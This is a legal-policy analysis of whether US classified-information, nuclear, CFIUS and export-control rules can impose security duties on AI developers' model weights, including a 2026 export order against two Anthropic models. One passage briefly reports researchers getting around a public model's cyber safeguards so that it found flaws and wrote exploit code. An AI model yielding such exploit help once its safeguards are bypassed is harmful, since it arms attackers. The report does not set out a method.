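The purchasing rules in *Safeguarding classified information within industry* require Defense Department offices, and agencies that use the department's security services, to use both DD Form 441 and DD Form 254 when a contractor needs access to classified information. The contract's security clause, FAR 52.204-2, also requires compliance with DD Form 441 and the rule, so a serious security failure can breach both the contract and the security agreement.

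DD Form 254 specifies the clearance level an individual contract requires, the kinds of classified information involved and the guidance to follow when marking documents. An AI developer with three classified contracts would usually have one DD Form 441 and three DD Forms 254.

A company that has signed only DD Form 441 has agreed to follow the rule but has not received instructions about any particular information. It cannot supply those instructions by writing its own DD Form 254 for its model weights, because DD Form 254 only conveys classification decisions that the government has already made.

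### What follows a breach

DCSA usually starts by describing the deficiencies in writing and expects the company to correct them. For serious problems, the rule provides two stronger measures, invalidation and revocation.

A company may not bid on or receive new classified contracts while its clearance is invalidated, but it can continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. Revocation ends the clearance, and the company can no longer perform classified work. The government can revoke a clearance when a company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or cannot comply with the rule.

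Invalidations and revocations are both rare. Jones, citing DCSA's budget documents, reports 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal year 2025. More than 99 percent of companies reviewed that year were rated satisfactory or better. The threat of either action may still influence a company's behavior, especially if the company depends on defense work.

The threat of invalidation could be weaker for a large AI developer. Invalidation does not stop a company from selling models to the public or unclassified services to agencies. A developer that earns 1 percent of its revenue from classified contracts has much less to lose than a traditional defense company that earns most of its revenue from them, although bad publicity might add to the harm. Individuals who illegally disclose classified information can also be prosecuted under separate criminal laws.

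### Signing without classified information

Suppose an AI developer with no need for classified information signs DD Form 441 because it wants to apply the program's security rules to its model weights. Its signature alone has no effect, because a government representative must also sign the agreement. DCSA has no reason to sign for a company without a sponsor.

If DCSA signs anyway, the developer would arguably have to appoint security officials, establish an insider-threat program and accept reviews from the date of the agreement. Section I does not expressly make the promise of security controls depend on receiving classified information, and one recital refers to measures that a company takes both before and after access.

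The rule's wording makes this reading hard to defend. The developer promises controls "in accordance with" the rule, which imposes duties only on contractors already found eligible for access, and the developer has not been found eligible. It also has no classified information to protect and no cleared employees for its insider-threat program to cover. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 filing, a company agrees to follow the security directives "in exchange for access to classified information", but the government gives this developer no access. A listing of the approved form, *Department of Defense Security Agreement*, likewise describes it as a legal basis for imposing the program's requirements on "eligible contractors".

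Even if a court accepted the broader reading, the government would have little leverage, because the developer would have no clearance to revoke and no classified contracts to lose. The developer could also cancel the agreement with 30 days' notice, and no duties would continue afterward because it would have no classified information.

A company that receives a clearance is a contractor under the rule, even if it never gets the classified documents it expected. It must keep its cleared officials, inspect itself every year, report foreign investment and tell the FBI about suspected espionage. But its insider-threat program covers only cleared personnel, and the rules for storing classified material do not apply to its unclassified weights.

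## When would a developer's model weights count as classified information?

Weights that a company trains at its own expense for its own customers are ordinarily unclassified, however dangerous the model is. They could become classified if they came to contain information that is already classified. An official could also classify them if the government owned or controlled them or had them made, and the Energy Department's leaders could classify them as nuclear weapons information.

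Whether the weights are classified matters even for a developer already in the program, because a cleared developer may keep unclassified weights on ordinary commercial servers and let any employee copy them. Bringing a developer into the program by license, grant or presidential order would do little to prevent the theft of its weights unless the weights were classified too.

### The ownership limit

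Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set four conditions for an original classification decision:

- An official with original classification authority makes the decision.
- The United States government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
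- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The weights of a frontier model could probably meet the conditions on category and damage. For example, an official could describe the damage a hostile intelligence service might do with a model that finds flaws in banking software. The obstacle is the ownership condition, which is also part of the order's definition of "information". A file that doesn't meet that condition is therefore not "information" under the order.

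Buying a subscription or license to use a model does not give an agency ownership of its weights, though a contract could transfer ownership. "Produced for" is harder to apply, because developers often adapt a general model for one customer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document containing a request for OpenAI to provide a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause. If a developer built a military version, that version's weights would arguably be "produced for" the government even if the developer kept the intellectual property, but the weights of the commercial model it started from would not be.

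The order does not define "control". An earlier classification order defined it as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, the government could not gain control of a company's weights simply by regulating the company, because no agency originated them. If control instead covered any legal power to restrict access, the ownership condition would exclude very little. Export rules already restrict who may receive many private technologies, and those technologies do not become classified as a result.

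The order's provision on compilations does not remove this limit for a private company's weights. The provision lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association that meets the order's standards. A model trained on millions of public documents might well reveal connections that no single document does, but those standards include the ownership condition.

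Even if the government owned the weights, the order would limit when officials could classify them. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, it stays unclassified.

### What a cleared company develops on its own

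Paragraph (f) of the NISP rule's *§ 117.13 Classification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a procedure for unsolicited proposals and for information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. If the contractor believes that new information may or should be classified, it must protect the information as though it were classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and submit it to an interested agency. Under the President's order, the agency has 30 days to decide. The contractor may still mark the material as proprietary, unless it derived the material from government information.

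For example, a cleared developer might find that its new commercial model can plan an effective attack on a power grid. If the company concludes that the weights should be classified, it has to protect them at the appropriate level while it waits, and it could hardly keep serving the model to the public during that time. This gives the developer a strong commercial reason not to reach that conclusion, and paragraph (f) does not let officials demand the weights for review.

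Under paragraph (f)(3), the information is eligible for classification only if it meets two conditions:

1. It incorporates classified information to which the contractor had prior access.
2. The government wholly or partly owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.

The President's order has no prior-access condition. The difference would matter if an agency paid a cleared developer, under an unclassified contract, to train a model on public data and then took ownership of the weights. If the model proved unexpectedly good at locating submarines, an official could classify the weights under the order, but the weights would be ineligible under paragraph (f)(3) because no classified information went into them.

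The order should prevail in that conflict. Officials get their authority to classify from the President, and section 117.13(a) of the rule refers to the order as the basis for original classification decisions. The prior-access condition is better read as describing the usual case. A developer could still cite it in a formal challenge to the classification. That challenge may go to an interagency appeals panel if the agency does not respond within 120 days. Purely commercial weights would not qualify as classified under either text, since both include the ownership condition.

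A NASA rule on proprietary information in proposals (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) shows what an agency can do about sensitive private information that it doesn't control. If NASA declines to support a proposal but thinks classification would be appropriate "if it were under Government jurisdiction", it should tell the company why safeguards make sense, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive. NASA should also look for another agency with a national security interest in the proposal. If it finds one, it should instruct the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified until that agency gives an opinion.

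Although the section uses the word "instructed", the opinion that follows is only "advisory", and the section includes no penalty for a company that ignores the instruction. If NASA cannot identify an interested agency, it tells the company that the proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction and refers the company to ISOO. Similarly, an official who examined a private developer's weights and found them alarming could explain the danger and urge the company to improve its security, but could not classify the weights.

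### Privately generated nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception, because it has no ownership condition. The Act's category of Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The President's order leaves this information to the Act.

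*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows the Energy Department to classify information that a private party generated without a government contract (10 CFR 1045.90). Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do this, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice doesn't have to reveal any details. The NISP rule still cites this power by its old section number, 10 CFR 1045.21.

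The regulation also lists criteria for deciding whether new nuclear information is Restricted Data. Officials consider whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. They start by presuming that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data and that mathematics, theoretical physics and the general effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified.

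In 1979 the government tested its power over private nuclear information by suing *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, to stop it from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November.

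No appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to suppress privately generated Restricted Data. If the Energy Department classified an AI developer's weights, the developer could raise the same question. Most developers of frontier models would have a weaker case than Morland in one respect, because they keep their weights secret and he wanted to publish his work. A company that wanted to release its weights publicly would have a case more like his.

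### Could weights contain a bomb design?

A commercial model might be able to produce an accurate, detailed design for a nuclear weapon. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model reliably gives the same secret design when asked, its weights arguably reveal that design, even though nobody could find it by reading the numbers in the file. The Secretary of Energy would then have a plausible basis for classifying the weights.

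The argument for treating weights as classified is weaker for a model that could derive a design from general physics through a long series of calculations. A good physics library can help a skilled engineer do the same, and the regulation presumes that basic science is unclassified. The design might then become Restricted Data when the model generates it, while the weights remain unclassified. The regulation has no test for distinguishing a model that contains a classified design from one that can derive it.

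A developer would also have difficulty finding out which kind of model it has. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. An Energy Department physicist who recognized a real design in a public chatbot's answer presumably could not confirm it to an uncleared developer either. Reliable testing therefore requires cleared people, usually under an agreement with the government.

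Even if the department classified a model's weights, the developer would not automatically receive a facility clearance. Its engineers would not be eligible to see a file on their own servers. The department would have to clear the company and some of its staff, take the file away, or negotiate some other arrangement. The developer might also retrain the model without the nuclear material and argue that the new weights were unclassified.

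The exception covers only nuclear information. A model would not contain Restricted Data merely because it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or break into a power company's computers, even if officials considered it a greater threat than a model containing nuclear information.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to information that the government does not own. The patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do so, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order ordinarily lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors who obey an order can claim compensation for losses it causes, but deliberate violations can lead to prosecution.

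A secrecy order could cover a new training method or a new design for AI chips. It is much less likely to cover model weights, because a patent application describes how an invention works and doesn't need to include billions of learned numbers. The Act also depends on the inventor applying for a patent, and a developer that treats its weights and methods as trade secrets never sends them to the patent office.

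### Which developers already do classified work

Several leading AI developers have recently had Pentagon agreements involving classified systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes documents in which the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

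In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model from these four companies on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It was available there through a partnership with Palantir, a defense software company. The other three companies' models were on unclassified systems.

Anthropic's position changed because of a dispute over contract terms. The company wanted to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief,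 about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September 10, and the rest was due to move by the end of that month.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The Intercept reports that a federal judge ruled for the company in August. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 25 that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the label, with one judge dissenting.

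Meanwhile, the department had signed up other suppliers. It reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified networks on February 27, and on May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on those networks. In a letter asking the Defense Secretary for the contract terms, US Senator Warren (2026) lists the eight as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. She notes that Reflection had not yet publicly released an AI model.

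These announcements do not specify which legal entity at each company holds a facility clearance, whether a developer relies on a cleared partner, as Anthropic may have done with Palantir, or whether the weights are classified. The supply chain label restricts the government's purchases but imposes no security requirements on Anthropic's weights. If Anthropic no longer needs any classified access, any facility clearance it holds can end, even though its models would be just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

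### Commercial weights at a company with a cleared subsidiary

A developer might train a model for the public and create a cleared subsidiary to sell it to the military. If the parent company owns the weights and keeps them in its own data centers, the subsidiary's clearance does not make the weights classified, because the government doesn't own or control them and the parent did not produce them for the government.

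Moving a copy into the subsidiary's secure facility would not make the weights classified either. The locks and guards there might protect that copy, but the parent's copies would be no safer, and a thief would look for the least protected copy.

Classified information could also leak in the other direction, from the subsidiary to the parent. The Intercept reported that the 2025 contracts allowed the Pentagon to give the four developers benchmark datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. If the subsidiary's engineers used a classified dataset to improve the parent's commercial model, the new weights might incorporate classified information. The company would then have a security incident on servers that also handle public traffic. A sensible developer would keep the subsidiary's data and training runs separate from the parent's, which would protect the government's secrets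 but add no protection for the original weights.

### A copy on a classified network

A developer can also install its commercial model on a network that the government has approved for classified work. Users there may type classified questions and upload classified documents, and the answers may be classified too. The network therefore needs strict controls on who can use it and how data can leave it. These controls also protect the weights, which are on the same system.

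Running a model on a classified network does not necessarily make its weights classified. The NISP rule's email provision covers a similar case. If someone sends a classified attachment over a classified system, and the body of the email has no classified information, the email must carry the attachment's classification level but is not itself a derivatively classified document. Similarly, an unclassified model could remain unclassified on a classified network, even though the system is protected at the level of the data it processes.

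Classification applies to information, and the same weights installed on a government network may also be on the developer's commercial servers. If an official classified the installed copy because the government controls it, the official would also have to treat every identical copy as classified, including copies the government does not control. It would be more practical to protect the installed copy as part of the network and leave the weights unclassified.

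The developer may also keep considerable control over the installed model. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", a set of filters and other controls on the model's use. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with clearances take part. OpenAI also states that it is not installing its models on "edge devices", equipment in the field where capture or theft would be easier.

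National laboratories raise the same issue. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. It says classified nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but AI training, data preparation and collaboration often take place in less restricted environments nearby. An intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear work.

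### A model trained further on classified data

Weights are most likely to become classified when a developer or agency trains the model on classified material. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to do this with copies of commercial models, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The training would happen in a data center approved for classified projects, and the Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data. Company staff would see classified data only in rare cases and with the appropriate clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder.

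Weights trained on secret reports would easily meet the ownership condition because they would be produced for the government, and probably by it as well. Staff could classify them derivatively, without an official making a new classification decision. Under the NISP rule, derivative classification includes rewording classified information or expressing it in a new form. A model that can repeat or summarize the secret reports in its training data fits that description well.

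The answer is less clear when the model retains very little. Training on a document changes the weights slightly, and the model may memorize one report word for word while retaining almost nothing of another. Neither the order nor the NISP rule sets a threshold for how much the model must retain before its weights count as classified. Since nobody can reliably identify which weights hold a particular secret, a cautious agency would treat the whole file as classified at the highest level of anything in the training data.

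The marking rules would also be awkward to follow. The person who classifies the new file has to list its source materials and carry forward the longest classification period among them, which could mean tracking many thousands of documents. Under the rules, a separate classified addendum is preferred when classified information makes up only a small part of a document. A developer could try something similar by confining the classified training to an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. The adapter would be classified, but the original file could remain unclassified.

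Even a properly classified model can reveal information to the wrong users. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department used one model, its answers might expose classified information to staff without the right clearance. An agency might therefore need different versions for different groups.

None of this would change the status of the commercial model that the government copied. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the developer's general technology could try to steal the original instead of the classified version.

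### Arnold's proposal to make models state secrets

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks the original weights need much stronger protection. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposed three levels of regulation. Low-risk models would be almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish certain information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.

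Under Arnold's proposal, high-risk models would need something close to military security. A new classification system would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Developers would use secure data centers audited by the government, and their staff would need federal vetting and clearances. A White House task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the thresholds, based on factors such as a model's ability to make decisions on its own, plan strategically and preserve its goals under pressure.

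Arnold mainly argues that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined foreign state. He cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center. The report also described a way to reconstruct a small AI model's design from its hardware's power consumption. Secure data centers take years to build, and Arnold fears that highly capable models will arrive sooner.

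According to Arnold, supporters of lighter regulation reply that developers already have good reasons to prevent theft and accidents, and that export controls can slow China down while American companies continue to innovate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a compromise that would require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but argues that it does not stop spies. The criticism is fair because a company can describe its security accurately and still have poor security.

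A more serious objection is that Arnold does not identify a law that would let the government classify a private company's model. He compares advanced AI with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons, but the Atomic Energy Act gives the government special authority over nuclear information, and the government can classify the cyberweapons that its own agencies build or order. Most commercial models neither involve nuclear information nor are built or ordered by an agency. His new classification system would need a legal basis other than the ownership condition in the President's order.

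A developer would also find it hard to run a commercial business on classified weights. Under the present order, a person may see classified information only to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer improving a chatbot for paying customers is not doing that. Many developers employ foreign citizens, who generally cannot get clearances. A new system could have different rules on access, but its drafters would have to decide whether millions of customers could keep using a model whose weights were classified.

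Arnold, who has written extensively about the harm caused by excessive government secrecy, accepts that secrecy has drawbacks. If the government classified the methods for building advanced models, university researchers might be unable to publish related work, and outside experts would find it harder to check a developer's safety claims. Officials could also be tempted to classify information to hide mistakes, although the present order forbids this.

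Much of Arnold's plan does not depend on classification. Congress could require background checks, insider-threat training and government audits of data centers without classifying the weights. CSIS more modestly suggests that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. Classification would mainly add a strict limit on who may see the weights and the threat of prosecution for people who disclose them.

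## Could a federal license carry the program's duties to an AI developer?

A federal license brings a company into the NISP only if the company needs classified information for the licensed activity. The licenses and approvals an AI developer is likely to hold do not create that need. But some of the laws behind them let an agency demand security measures on its own authority. Export control law gives the government the most leverage, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law against two of Anthropic's models.

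### Nuclear licensees and access permits

The program's licensees are mainly nuclear companies. Under 10 CFR Part 95, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on facility clearances, a licensee that needs classified information for its licensed work must get a facility clearance and protect the information. A company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges is a typical case, because much of the centrifuge technology is classified. The commission also licenses hospitals to use radioactive materials, but they don't need a facility clearance because that work doesn't require classified information.

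The Energy Department issues access permits under 10 CFR Part 725 that let companies see, for their own business, Restricted Data with civilian uses. The Department of Defense's NISP rule defines these permit holders. An AI developer might want such a permit to build a model for designing nuclear fuel. The developer would then have to protect the Restricted Data and any model that contained it, but the permit would not make its chatbot classified.

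Freight companies are in a similar position. The rule defines a cleared commercial carrier as one that has a Secret facility clearance and legal authority to transport Secret and Confidential material. A carrier that provides only a constant-surveillance service for Confidential shipments does not need a facility clearance.

An AI developer that built a reactor to power its data center would need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If running the reactor required classified information, the developer would also need a clearance. The program's duties would then cover that information, but not the model weights in the data center.

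### Foreign-investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can attach binding conditions to its approval, although the approval is not a license in the ordinary sense.

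The committee gets this power from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which does not require the company to have classified information. If a foreign fund wanted a board seat at an AI developer, the committee could insist on a government-approved security officer, outside audits and a ban on the fund's staff seeing model weights. These terms resemble the NISP's arrangements for foreign ownership, but the two reviews are separate, so a developer could sign a strict agreement with the committee and still have no facility clearance.

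The conditions must address a national security risk that results from the transaction. The committee could therefore bar a foreign investor from accessing the weights, but it would have difficulty using a small investment to justify vetting every engineer as a safeguard against spies who have no connection to the investor.

A developer can usually avoid these conditions by raising money elsewhere or by giving the investor fewer rights. Avoiding them is harder after a deal has closed, because the President can order the investor to sell its stake. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centers may also have few investors to choose from.

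### Communications licenses and federal land

Most AI developers reach customers over other companies' networks, so they do not need major communications licenses. Some large technology companies do, because they own undersea cables or satellites. When an applicant has foreign owners, Team Telecom, a group of national security agencies, can advise the Federal Communications Commission to attach conditions to the license.

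These conditions can include screening staff, logging access and admitting government inspectors. The commission imposes them under its power to license communications in the public interest and a separate law on undersea cables. They apply to the licensed network, so if a company trained a model in Iowa and owned a cable to Denmark, the commission could require guards and access logs at the cable station but would have a weak argument for requiring them at the training cluster. A company could also avoid the conditions by renting capacity on someone else's cable.

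A lease of federal land could involve the weights more directly. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure opened federal sites to data centers, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Developers on those sites would have had to meet security standards that covered model weights. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued another that also offers federal land for data centers.

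An agency that leases out land has a landlord's powers as well as a regulator's. The law on leasing military land, for example, allows terms that promote the national defense. The Army could therefore make a tenant guard its servers, screen its staff and accept inspections, even if the tenant never handled a classified document. These terms would protect only the copy of the weights at that site. The developer could also avoid them by building on private land, although it might have to wait longer for an electricity connection.

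### How an export license can impose security duties

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover commercial goods, software and technology. Companies do not need classified information to apply for a license. The State Department separately licenses exports of weapons technology, some of which is classified. Exporters of classified technology must follow the NISP rule because classified information is involved.

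Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule. If BIS controlled a developer's weights, a British researcher in San Francisco on a work visa might need a license to access them, but an American colleague would not.

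BIS can attach security conditions to such a license. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says each application covers one foreign employee and includes a résumé. Approval can depend on the safeguards in the company's technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and how. Chip makers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have used these plans for decades. BIS looks for six elements in a plan, all of which resemble NISP duties.

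| Element | Technology control plan | NISP |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Managers commit to the plan | A cleared senior official is accountable for security |
| Personnel | The company screens its own staff | The government investigates and clears staff |
| Physical security | The company controls access to the technology | The government approves storage of classified material |
| Information security | The company controls and logs access | The government authorizes systems for classified work |
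| Training | Staff learn the plan's rules | Cleared staff receive security training |
| Checks | The company evaluates itself | The company inspects itself and the government conducts reviews |

Unlike the NISP, the plan protects controlled technology whether or not it is classified, so it could cover an AI developer's commercial weights. Just Security recommends that developers match the vetting to the job. Most staff would go through only basic checks. People who query unreleased models would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

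Developers would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a stored file. This is advice that BIS does not require every developer to follow. California law may also complicate counterintelligence checks, because when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone, that person has a right to request a copy of the report.

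BIS can impose conditions only where there is an export to license. A developer that employed only US citizens and permanent residents, and kept its weights in the United States, would have no reason to apply for a license. Few leading developers could work this way. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many are probably citizens or permanent residents by now, so a smaller share would need licenses. But while an application is pending, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work, and losing even a few key researchers for months could delay a model.

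### The January 2025 rule on chips and weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made export licenses a regular part of protecting model weights. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for some provisions.

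The rule created a new control category for weights, ECCN 4E091, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the main exemptions were for openly published weights and for closed models less powerful than the best open ones. An exception also let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export their closed weights without an individual license, except to countries under an arms embargo.

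The rule also required stringent security for developers to store the weights of the most advanced US models abroad. Foreign data centers had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and personnel to get a general authorization to receive advanced chips. A company could therefore take on serious security duties without seeing any classified information.

However, the storage conditions did not cover weights that stayed in the United States. A developer that kept its weights in Oregon with poor security would have had to meet the conditions for a copy in Norway but not for the original. The rule's main purpose was to control where advanced AI capabilities went, and it would have done little about a spy in a developer's American office.

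In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that companies should prepare for the rule because enough of it would probably survive the change of administration. On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it.

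Commerce never finished rescinding the rule. In May 2026 GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review, because Commerce had not taken the formal steps. The law firms Pillsbury and Miller & Chevalier both note that the rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the latter in its mid-2026 review of export controls. The control on weights therefore still formally exists, and a future administration could arguably revive it by resuming enforcement.

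### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, Commerce used a faster method, the "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to a company to impose a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

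On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

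Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company could in theory have kept serving Americans without a license, but in practice it could not refuse the license terms and keep offering those models.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

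On June 26 Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic could now give it, without a license, to approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the power to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access resumed on July 1.

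### The terms Anthropic accepted

The published terms include none of the NISP's main duties. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

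Anthropic made four broader commitments of its own:

- Government evaluators would get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about serious misuse and about ways around its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work toward a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

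These commitments mostly concern what users can do with a model. None of them requires Anthropic to vet its engineers, keep its weights in a particular kind of facility, limit foreign ownership or admit security inspectors. The industry standard or the protocols for future models might cover theft of weights, but the published terms do not require them to.

Commerce also did not issue a license with conditions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that a license "is no longer required". But in a letter seen by the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he reserved the right to consider a new license requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. That gives the commitments some of the force of license conditions.

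### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 Act, covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, covers exports that might go to foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies to specific countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country.

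A bigger difficulty is that a person who types a question into a model may not be receiving an export, since the user sees only an answer and never gets the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under those rules, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

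Commerce could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on many of a model's answers, a technique called distillation, so access gradually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, but the rules do not treat showing a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

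The government's case would be much stronger for the weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export control, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A control limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would have affected foreign employees who work with the files, who are among the people a security plan needs to cover. Commerce therefore has firmer authority over who can copy a model than over who can use it, but its June order went far beyond the weights.

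Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could decide which technical features make a model dangerous and publish a control in a temporary category of its list. All developers would then know which models need a license, and BIS could apply similar security conditions to each.

### A licensing system in practice

Several critics argue that the government now licenses advanced models without a licensing law. President Trump's June 2 executive order on early government access to models disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Anthropic order came ten days later, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls it "the mandatory preclearance regime" that the June 2 order had disclaimed. On June 26, a former White House AI adviser wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary program was a compulsory approval system.

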